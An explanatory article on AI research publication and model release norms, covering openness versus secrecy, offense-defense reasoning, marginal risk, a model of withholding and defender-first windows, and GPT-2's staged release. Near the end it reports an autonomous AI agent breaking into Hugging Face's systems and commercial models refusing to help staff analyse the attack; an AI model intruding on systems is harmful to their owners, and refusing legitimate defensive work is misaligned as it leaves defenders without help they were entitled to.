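# Publication and Release Norms in AI Research: Safety, Openness and Scientific Progress

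## What are the publishing and sharing norms of AI research?

AI research produces papers, code, datasets and trained models. *Publication norms* are shared expectations about whether to make these public, when, and in how much detail. Few laws govern these decisions, and researchers mostly follow what their colleagues do and what employers, conferences and journals expect. AI's norms have been unusually open. For most of the 2010s, the field expected teams to post good results quickly, where anyone could read them for free.

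The decision matters outside the profession because much AI research is *dual use*, meaning that the same result or tool can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A program that finds security holes in software is useful both to attackers and to the firm that wants to close them. *Misuse* is the deliberate harmful use of a result or model by someone who obtains it, as distinct from accidents and design faults. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, states that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", but also that it is prudent to restrict access where misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, put these two principles side by side and asked how a field might honour both.

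### Norms, laws and habits

Norms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), are social rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and they can work without a written law. A law binds people whatever others do, and courts can enforce it. Norms also differ from habits. A researcher who backs up her files every evening would continue even if all her colleagues stopped, and none of them cares if she skips a night. But a researcher who posts her code with her paper usually does so partly because her colleagues do, and partly because she expects them to think less of her if she doesn't.

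Philosophers call this a conditional preference, meaning that a person prefers to follow a rule provided that others follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people conform only when they have this preference and also believe that others will conform. Their conduct then confirms that belief, which is why a norm can last for decades with nobody in charge of it. The same mechanism can end a norm, because once enough respected people stop sharing, those who shared because everyone else did no longer have a reason to.

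In 2018, thousands of machine-learning researchers signed a statement refusing to write for, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal announced by the publisher of *Nature*. They disapproved of the journal charging readers, although this was legal and ordinary in other sciences. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the backlash, along with top conferences' growing demands for code and data, as signs of how strong the norm of openness was.

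The idea that scientific findings belong to everyone is much older than AI. In 1942, the American sociologist Robert Merton described it as one of four norms that govern science and called it "communism" (later writers prefer "communalism"). Under this norm, a discovery grows out of the work of a whole community and belongs to that community, so a scientist who keeps it secret breaks the rules. In a study of disputes over who discovered what, Merton argued in the 1950s that scientists give up control of their findings in return for recognition for having been first, which they can claim only by publishing. This largely explains the pace of AI publishing, since several teams are often chasing the same result and a dated paper settles which of them got there first.

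Researchers publish their findings in return for credit, but this arrangement depends on credit being the best reward on offer. A company can offer them salary and shares instead, and it can earn more from a finding that its rivals do not have.

### From an announcement to the weights

What outsiders can do with a research result depends on the form in which it is released. Suppose a team has trained a model to find security holes in software. If the team only announces this in a blog post or press release, readers learn only that it is possible, though a rival team that had doubted it now knows where to put its effort. A paper also describes the method. A well-equipped group could use it to rebuild the model, but this would take months of work and a lot of guessing, because papers routinely leave out important details. Releasing the *code*, the programs that the team wrote to train and test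 the model, removes most of the guessing. If the team also releases the *data*, the examples from which the model learned, a competent group with enough computing power can repeat the whole training run.

The remaining forms let outsiders use the finished model. Under *hosted access*, which policy writers also call *structured access*, the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and lets people send requests through a web page or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another). Users need little expertise. The developer can monitor requests, refuse some, ban customers or switch the service off. *Model weights* are the learned numbers, often many billions, that make a trained model work. Anyone who has them can run the model privately and alter it, including by training away any refusals the developer built in. A model has *open weights* if anyone may download them, and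 the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

This ordering is rough, because a novice gets more from a hosted model than from weights she has no hardware to run, while a well-funded group gets far more from the weights. *Release* is the general word for making any of these artefacts (code, data, weights or a usable model) available to people outside the team.

People use "open" in different senses when they describe AI models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) points out that many commentators call a model "open source" when its developers have published only the final weights and not the data or source code. *When Openness Fails* (2025) borrows a more careful scheme, which distinguishes three things people may mean by "open": the properties of the release (the licence, the list of published components), the actions it permits (use, study, modification,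 sharing), or the effects they hope for, such as independence from a large supplier. A model can be open in one of these senses but not another. For example, a developer may publish every component on a checklist, and a user may still be unable to modify the model in practice.

Each form also has its usual place, where checks are limited. Papers tend to go first to arXiv, a free online archive of *preprints*, which are papers that no referee has yet approved. Moderators check whether a submission is on topic and resembles scholarship, but they do not verify the results. Large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR do send papers to referees, who are other researchers judging whether the work is sound, new and interesting. But authors commonly post to arXiv before the referees have reported, so those papers are already public even if a conference rejects them. Code usually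 goes to GitHub, and weights and datasets to Hugging Face, two company-run websites where anyone with an account can upload. Automatic scanners look for malicious files and staff take material down after complaints, but nobody has to approve an ordinary upload beforehand.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what gets past these checks. It examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mainly social science preprints) and PubMed Central (biomedical articles), looking for references to works that do not exist, a characteristic error of language models. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone. Invented references are about the easiest fault to catch, since a search will expose them, so checks that miss this many are unlikely to catch a sound paper that would help an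 attacker. The archives have begun to react to the volume of poor manuscripts. arXiv suspended review articles (papers that survey other papers) in early 2026, according to *AI, libraries, and literacy*, an article on the use of AI in medical librarians' publishing. That measure filters for quality, and in most cases the people who produced a result and their employer must still judge whether it could do harm.

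AI researchers have more options than publishing or keeping quiet. Whittlestone and Ovadya break the decision into content (what to release), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). They also observe that the usual choice in each category was often not the most open one. Few groups always published a system that outsiders could easily run, and many papers came without the models, data and code needed for straightforward replication. The reasons were mostly practical or commercial. Since nearly all AI researchers already hold something back, they have to decide how much to withhold and on what grounds.

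### More sharing at conferences, less from the leading companies

Over the past decade, the norm of openness has strengthened in some parts of the field and weakened in others. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) found that the proportion of experimental papers sharing both code and data at five leading AI conferences rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, and uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have also released a series of capable open-weight models.

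Developers of the most capable systems, by contrast, usually don't release their training code. The research group Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of "notable" models, chosen for technical advance, historical significance or heavy citation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses this list to track how developers release their models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code, and only 4 had open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. API access was the most common form of release in 2025, at 45 of the 95 models, followed by unrestricted open weights.

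OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the number of parameters (roughly, how many weights a model has), the size of the training data and the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates real growth because counts for the largest models are no longer published. Outsiders can recover some of the missing information. Epoch AI, for example, estimates the computing power used to train a model from the hardware or by counting arithmetic operations. Those estimates have kept rising, but they don't show what data was used or which methods worked.

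The list is hand-picked and doesn't include every AI model, so the exact proportions are less reliable than their direction, which is hard to doubt.

Both trends can be true because the conference figures cover thousands of papers a year that researchers chose to submit, while the AI Index covers a few dozen prominent models. Industry built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and academia on its own built one. Even when university groups share their code carefully, this does not affect how much anyone knows about the leading commercial systems.

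Selection probably plays a part too. The proportion of conference papers with an industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that what companies still submit may be essentially academic research, whose code and data no longer give them a competitive edge. If so, the conferences' good record is partly due to companies not submitting the work they most want to keep to themselves. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds a compatible pattern in funding. The industry-funded share of papers has fallen by 14% since 2020, while other researchers have engaged more with industry-funded work.

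Counting conference and journal papers can understate how much companies disclose, because companies now put much of it in their own blog posts and technical reports. Some of these documents are long and informative, but they are not peer reviewed, and the company alone decides what goes in them. The finding about parameters and training data still holds, because the companies have not published those facts in any format.

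The best-documented case of a company changing its own publication rules is Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for papers to protect the company's competitive edge (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit (extract reproduced in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*). Papers in which Gemini, Google's main model, compared badly with rivals might not be published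 at all, according to ITdaily's summary of the newspaper's findings, *Gemini Above All*.

Most of this account comes from anonymous sources who spoke to one newspaper, some of whom had left the company and may have been resentful. DeepMind disputed little of it, replying that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, confirmed the general trend in an interview with Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. He said some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore" because of commercial pressure, which he called a shame but understandable.

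Merton's bargain implies that scientists who lose credit for their work will object, and some did. "If you're not allowed to publish, that's a career killer for a researcher," one of them told the *Financial Times*, and ITdaily reports that some left directly because of the rules. Figures that Nolan obtained from the data company Zeki show that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, but the rules probably do not explain much of it. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic and another 14% to OpenAI, and both companies withhold the same training details about their largest models as Google does. Staff also cited cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that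 had not yet gone public. Researchers seem to value the chance to publish, but what other companies offer can evidently matter more to them.

These counts also exclude models that a company uses internally and never releases. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers what laboratories would do with models able to carry out AI research themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected the laboratories to keep such models in-house and a fifth expected a public release. This is a forecast by a small group, but their reasoning follows from the incentives, since a model that speeds up research is worth most to a developer whose competitors lack it. Some of them also saw pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money from the models, leaks by insiders and the industry's tendency to boast.

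### Commercial secrecy and safety secrecy

A company may withhold a result to keep it from competitors (commercial secrecy) or from people who would do harm with it (safety secrecy). Society has a fairly strong reason to let a company withhold instructions for a weapon, but no special reason to help it protect its lead over competitors.

Commercial and safety motives for withholding research should, in principle, lead to different choices. A developer worried only about competitors would guard whatever makes training cheaper or products better, suppress unflattering comparisons, and sell access to the finished model to anyone who pays. A developer worried only about misuse would withhold the specific dangerous parts, even when releasing them would cost no sales, and publish the rest. By that standard, much current practice looks commercial. For example, a parameter count is of some interest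 to a rival but little use to a criminal, and publishing a comparison that Gemini lost would not endanger anyone.

In other cases, such as DeepMind's, the motive for withholding research is harder to judge. ITdaily reports that the laboratory blocked some papers revealing vulnerabilities in other companies' AI systems to avoid appearing "hostile". A security researcher might delay the same paper so that the other company could fix the flaw first. Similarly, the six-month wait could protect a business whose advantage fades quickly or give defenders time to prepare. The reported motive was competition, but people outside the company know that only because insiders talked to a journalist.

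OpenAI made the code and weights of GPT-1, its first large language model, freely available. In 2023, its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports other observers' reply that the secrecy began just as the models became economically useful, when it would let developers keep more of the models' value. The timing doesn't show which motive was behind the secrecy, because models became both more profitable and more dangerous as they became more capable. Either motive would have led to secrecy at about the same time, and OpenAI's people may well have had both.

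In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of an earlier model, GPT-2, citing concerns about malicious applications. Critics suspected a third motive, publicity. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that the decision was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

Outsiders struggle to judge such disputes because the company is usually withholding the evidence they would need. To check that a result is dangerous, they would have to see it, or at least a detailed account of how someone might use it, and publishing that account would reveal some of what the company meant to protect. A company with purely commercial reasons for withholding research also has an incentive to cite safety, because it sounds better. Internal review does not help outsiders tell which reason applies, since a review for safety and a review for commercial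 value can both stop a paper from being published. Google stated in 2019 that it reviewed research for the risk of abuse before sharing it, and by 2025, according to its own scientists, its AI laboratory was reviewing papers for their value to competitors.

In 2019, when most of the field still published nearly everything, Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that laboratories would use the risk of misuse "as an excuse for simply keeping research advances to themselves", and that this would concentrate power over AI among a wealthy few. They proposed settling in advance who takes part in publication decisions and by what process, so that outsiders would not have to rely solely on a laboratory's word.

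## Does publishing help attackers or defenders more?

The safety argument for withholding research rests on the claim that publication would help people who want to do harm more than the people trying to stop them. Researchers who favour openness usually reply that attackers will work out the method anyway, and that nobody can prepare a defence against something they have not seen. Both replies were common in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2. They came largely from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program normally publish it eventually.

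*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether these replies apply to AI. It considers only the security value of disclosure, which is roughly the misuse that a publication helps prevent minus the misuse it makes possible. A paper can do badly on this measure and still be worth publishing for its benefits to medicine or the economy, so the framework is only one input to a decision about publishing.

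### What attackers gain

The gain to attackers depends first on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call *counterfactual possession*. If attackers would probably discover a method themselves or learn it from one another, publishing it adds little harm. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may well employ people who could rebuild a published language model. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging by the most capable attacker, because many others have less talent and computing power. The answer also depends on what researchers publish. Many groups could rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside the research community could have come up with the idea.

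Attackers might also get the knowledge from another research team's publication. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that a rival will release the same result in a few months. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this possibility from their calculation, because if every team reasoned this way, they would all publish. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is clearly the right question for someone setting a norm. It is less obviously right for a single team with no influence over the others, because the rival's paper will come out whatever that team does.

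How much attackers gain from publication also depends on whether they can use the research. They have to find and understand it, and they may need money, equipment and skills that a paper can't supply. Defensive research can help them too. For example, they can use the design of a system for detecting fake text to work out how to evade it.

These factors imply that publication most helps attackers who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what is released. A scientific insight most helps strong groups that had not quite reached it. Code most helps weaker groups, since a strong group could write its own from the paper, and model weights most help people who cannot afford the training run. Withholding the weights while publishing the paper therefore changes which attackers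 benefit, as well as how much they benefit.

### What defenders gain, and why software is a special case

Defenders may also have the knowledge already. When the misuse would happen on a social network, the defender is often a company like Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and would probably find the result before most attackers. Warning defenders is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters, and it is redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology.

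New information helps defenders only if they can understand it, enough people work on a solution, a solution exists, and it reaches everyone at risk. Software flaws largely meet these conditions. The maker can often write a patch (a small correction to the program) within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the same flaw unaided, so keeping it secret gives little protection. These are good reasons to publish software flaws, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

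Other fields lack such an easy fix. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that no simple and fully effective countermeasure existed short of giving up master keys, which would mean replacing locks by hand, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing the flaw was normal in his own field, where a software update can often fix a problem quickly. Publishing nuclear weapons research helps defenders even less, since the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one.

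Much misuse of AI exploits people and institutions, which are at least as hard to patch as locks. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, a useful and deeply ingrained habit that no software update can remove. Advising the public to trust nothing they hear would make people doubt true information as well.

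Publishing a model can help people build software that detects its output, which is a common argument for release, but detection has limits. Researchers at the University of Washington built a fake-news generator called Grover to study the threat. When they filtered its articles through a detector, the ones that got through were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many of them. Attackers can do the same filtering if they have the detector. Even a good detector may be impractical to use. Detecting the call in which an executive's voice was cloned would have required monitoring telephone calls, at considerable expense and with false alarms about ordinary conversations.

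Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were writing mainly about models that imitate people, but current models can also find flaws in software. Releasing such a model gives defenders more to do than reporting a single flaw for one company to fix, because every user can then search any program for flaws. Defenders can patch these flaws, but they have to produce, test and install the patches as fast as attackers find openings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, treats the balance between attack and defence here as an open question, since the tools that let defenders patch early may also help attackers find their targets.

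### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging open-weight models by their *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. This made arguments of the form "attackers could do this already" more systematic. For example, releasing a language model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens may add little risk if people can already find the same information with a web search.

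Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An assessor names the threat and the people behind it, then describes how much of this misuse already happens and what defences exist. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily new defences could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps, six were incomplete. They add that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show on its own that open models make society less safe.

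"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" examines the marginal risk of open models in two cases. The researchers judged the risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, non-experts could then use the adapted models, and many of these models ran on a laptop or phone.

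The finding about software flaws is now dated, a possibility the paper acknowledged. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improved models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues were citing analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyber operations. Marginal risk therefore needs to be reassessed for each generation of models.

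A harder problem is choosing what to compare a new model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers were inconsistent in their safety policies about which one they meant. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline. With a competitor baseline, a company might weaken its safeguards after a rival released a similar model with weaker ones.

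Bengio and colleagues object that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each looks acceptable. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1%, and each of ten successive releases adds half a percentage point. No release looks alarming compared with the model before it, but after all ten the chance is 6%, six times what it was at the start.

Comparing developers with their competitors can also make each one's contribution to a risk look small when the total is very large. The discussion under *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post attacking the concept as an excuse for unacceptable risks, includes an example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. Together they make a disaster 99.2% likely. If one stops, the figure falls only to 96%, so each can say its own marginal risk is about three percentage points.

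A defender of the concept has a good answer to the first example. The moving baseline hides the small increases, and a developer can avoid this by also reporting risk against a fixed baseline. If that baseline were set in 2023, the report on the tenth release would show the whole rise since then. The defender can add that a decision affects only the risk that the release itself would add. If criminals already have a dangerous capability, refusing to release another copy gives up the benefits without preventing any harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, noted in 2025 that a fixed standard gives clear benchmarks but could handicap a careful developer whose rivals continue with weaker safeguards, while a moving one invites "risk creep".

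The example of the three developers is harder to answer because each developer's calculation is correct. Only an agreement among them would reduce the total risk much, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to choose a policy for the whole field. Although marginal risk is a sound measure of one release's effect, it is a poor guide to setting a rule for everybody.

Even for a single release, the claim that "it's already out there" is often weaker than it sounds. Williams and colleagues argue that when a competitor has already released an unsafe model, a second one adds no misuse risk only if would-be attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An amateur, for example, may use the best-known model and give up if it refuses.

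### A model of who is delayed

An amateur and a state intelligence agency respond differently to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues observe that removing a model from hosting websites significantly hinders many casual misusers, but motivated ones can still find a copy. Commey (2026) builds a mathematical model based on this difference in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. He assumes that a laboratory already has a dual-use AI model and compares how its release choices would affect society as a whole.

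Three groups can use the capability:

- *Sophisticated adversaries* are states, organised criminals and others with the means to pursue a *substitute*, another route to a comparable capability. They might steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through intermediaries, or wait for a foreign release.
- *Opportunists* have few resources and act when access is cheap and easy. Open release mainly increases their number.
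- *Defenders* are the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect systems, often with limited means of their own.

The laboratory has four options. It can restrict use of the model, for example by hosting it (*controlled access*), or give selected defenders the model for a set period before the public gets it (a *defender-first window*). It can also publish the weights at once, either with safeguards, such as trained refusals, or with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards completely. In his baseline, the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but make the model 13% less useful for defence.

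If the laboratory restricts access, adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for a substitute. Commey models these waits as exponentially distributed, so a group's chance of getting a substitute in the next week doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. A single rate then describes each group, and the average wait is one divided by that rate. His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries (an average wait of about 1.05 years) and 0.70 a year for defenders (about 1.43 years). Rates for separate routes add up. If theft had a rate of 0.25 and a rival's release 0.70, an adversary with both routes open would have a rate of 0.95.

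These rates are illustrative assumptions. Commey discounts the future at 35% a year, so that early access counts for more than late access. Under restriction, a group with rate r keeps a fraction r/(r + 0.35) of the discounted use it would have had under immediate release, which is 73% for adversaries and 67% for defenders. Restriction therefore takes away 27% of the adversaries' discounted use and 33% of the defenders', and in this respect it hurts defenders more than the adversaries it is aimed at. Commey proves that this happens whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do.

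Both losses shrink with a lower discount rate. At 5% a year, adversaries would lose only 5% of their use and defenders about 7%. A delay of roughly a year matters a good deal to someone concerned with the next two years, but very little to someone concerned with the next thirty.

### What immediate release adds after a year

A policymaker may prefer to pick a date and estimate how much more capable each group would be by then if the laboratory released the model today. Under restriction, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is exp(−rate × t). Release gives the whole group the capability at once, so the average gain at year t is also exp(−rate × t).

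In Commey's model, after one year, release has added exp(−0.95) = 0.39 of the capability to sophisticated adversaries and exp(−0.70) = 0.50 to defenders. These adversaries gain less because most of them would have had a substitute by then. Opportunists gain nearly the whole capability because Commey assumes they have hardly any way to get a substitute.

The defenders' edge is fragile. It assumes that the capability is equally useful to both groups, and it disappears if adversaries get about 1.3 times as much use out of it. It also depends on adversaries finding substitutes faster than defenders do. If adversaries found them at a rate of only 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release would add nearly four times as much to the adversaries (0.82) as to the defenders (0.22).

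Opportunists are a bigger threat to the case for release. Suppose that a unit of capability does as much harm in an adversary's hands as it prevents in a defender's. At the baseline rates, the defenders' edge is then 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. Opportunists receive a full unit, so they cancel the edge if they do even 11% as much harm with it as the adversaries would. Release could still be worthwhile for privacy, competition or research, which Commey counts separately. But the popular argument that serious attackers will get the technology anyway is, by itself, a weak case for open weights, because it applies only to the people whom restriction was least likely to stop.

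The argument against restricting a model is stronger when a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, because restriction then leaves that state's capability unchanged and deprives defenders of a tool. Commey concludes that restriction in this case can be justified only by the other harms it avoids, such as opportunistic misuse and losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights.

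### How long a head start defenders need

A defender-first window gives selected defenders access to a model before its public release, which is meant to help them without also helping opportunistic attackers. Defenders gain a head start only if their protections are in place before the release and before adversaries find a substitute for the model. Early access alone is not enough, because a patch protects a system only once it is installed.

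Let m be the rate at which defenders deploy protection and s the rate at which adversaries find a substitute. The probability that defenders finish in a short interval dx around time x is m × exp(−mx) dx, and the probability that adversaries still have nothing at that moment is exp(−sx). Multiplying the two, and adding up over every moment from the start of the window to its end at time t, gives the chance of success:

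m/(m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s)t))

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed, and the second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

If defenders need six months on average (m = 2), adversaries keep the baseline rate (s = 0.95), and the window lasts half a year, the first part is 2/2.95 = 0.68 and the second is 1 − exp(−1.475) = 0.77. Their product is about 52%. The same formula gives the other figures below.

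| Length of window | Defenders need 6 months on average, adversaries 1.05 years | Defenders need 2 years, adversaries 1.05 years | Defenders need 6 months, adversaries 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| 6 months | 52% | 18% | 32% |
| 1 year | 64% | 26% | 33% |
| No limit | 68% | 34% | 33% |

Lengthening the window soon stops helping. Against adversaries who need three months, a six-month window does almost as well as a permanent one, and defenders still lose two times out of three. Speeding up deployment helps more. With a one-year window and the baseline adversaries, cutting the defenders' average deployment time from two years to six months raises their chance of winning from 26% to 64%. A laboratory planning a window should therefore help recipients test and install fixes, and Commey suggests tying the public release to testing and installation milestones.

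The formula is probably optimistic because it ignores the chance that a selected defender leaks the model, which grows with the number of recipients. It also describes a single representative deployment, whereas real defenders finish at different times and some never get access. Commey accounts for these differences by giving the window less *reach*. In his baseline, it benefits about half as much of the defensive community as open release does.

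### No policy wins everywhere

Commey compares all four policies by adding up their benefits over time, then subtracting harm and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. In his model, harm grows more than proportionally as adversaries' lead over defenders widens. He then varies thirteen inputs together across 2,048 combinations and records which policy scores best in each. In the table, a welfare score closer to zero is better.

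| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations where it is best | Where it tends to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | Moderate opportunistic misuse, especially with fast adversaries |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | Higher opportunistic misuse, with broad defensive access still valuable |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | Severe opportunistic misuse and slow adversaries |
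| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | Very little opportunistic misuse |

Each policy is best for some inputs. The share of cases in which a policy is best is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. At the baseline, the best policy is a window of 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum he allowed, and he warns against reading that length as a recommendation.

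In this model, at least, the amount of harm that amateurs would do has more influence on whether to keep the weights closed than the speed of adversaries does. The share of controlled access rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest, whereas it falls from 25.3% for the slowest quarter of adversaries to 12.9% for the fastest. Public argument about open weights, however, tends to concentrate on whether China or organised crime would get the technology regardless.

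### The numbers nobody has

Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would need and that remain unmeasured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different kinds of defenders take to get one that they may legally use, and what it costs them;
- how long it takes to go from having a model to having working protection in place;
- how many attackers only easy public access would enable, and how much harm they would do;
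- how much extra protection comes from wide participation, and whether capability turns more cheaply into attack or into defence;
- how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has produced the closest thing to a measurement of substitute times. Commey reports the institute's July 2026 finding that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag were the adversaries' average wait, they would obtain substitutes at a rate of between 1.7 and 3 a year, and immediate release would add only 5% to 18% of the capability to what they would have had after a year anyway. But the lag between release dates doesn't measure how long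 a particular group needs to get a model working for a particular purpose. Some adversaries may have stolen a model earlier, and others may never manage to use one.

The finding also reveals a weakness in Commey's model, which treats the waiting times of adversaries and defenders as independent. A rival's open-weight release reaches both groups, and opportunists, on the same day. If comparable open weights do appear within about half a year, opportunists soon have a substitute, and the estimate that immediate release gives them nearly the whole capability is too high. If substitutes arrive at a rate of 2 a year, release would add only 14% of the capability after a year. This strengthens the case for release when rivals are close behind, but justifying release by what competitors do also lets risk accumulate across the industry.

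How far opportunists can use open weights depends on hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models, helped produce the framework and has an interest in its conclusion, but the hardware requirements are real. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its Kimi K3. An amateur cannot run that at home but could rent access from a company that hosts the model, and smaller versions of large models often follow. Hardware was also little barrier to using the image generators that Kapoor and colleagues worried about, which needed only a phone.

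Safeguards hindered defenders in one well-documented case. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. They finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Such refusals can delay defenders in an emergency, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often that happens. Commey notes that nobody ran the same analysis with and without the open model, so it is also unknown how much the model helped.

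## What has holding back or staging the release of AI models achieved?

OpenAI withheld the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, because they feared misuse. Each company said the delay would give others time to prepare. Both then published a good deal about the months that followed, so outsiders can roughly check whether anyone used the time to prepare.

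### GPT-2's four stages

GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue almost any opening passage for several paragraphs. About half its samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but it sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* and said it would not release the model's weights, training code or training data. It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It gave researchers a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other groups could rebuild GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give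 the field more time to discuss what to do about such systems.

In May the company settled on a *staged release*, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next.

| Stage (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of the output of all four sizes, for research on detection |
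| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report, a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

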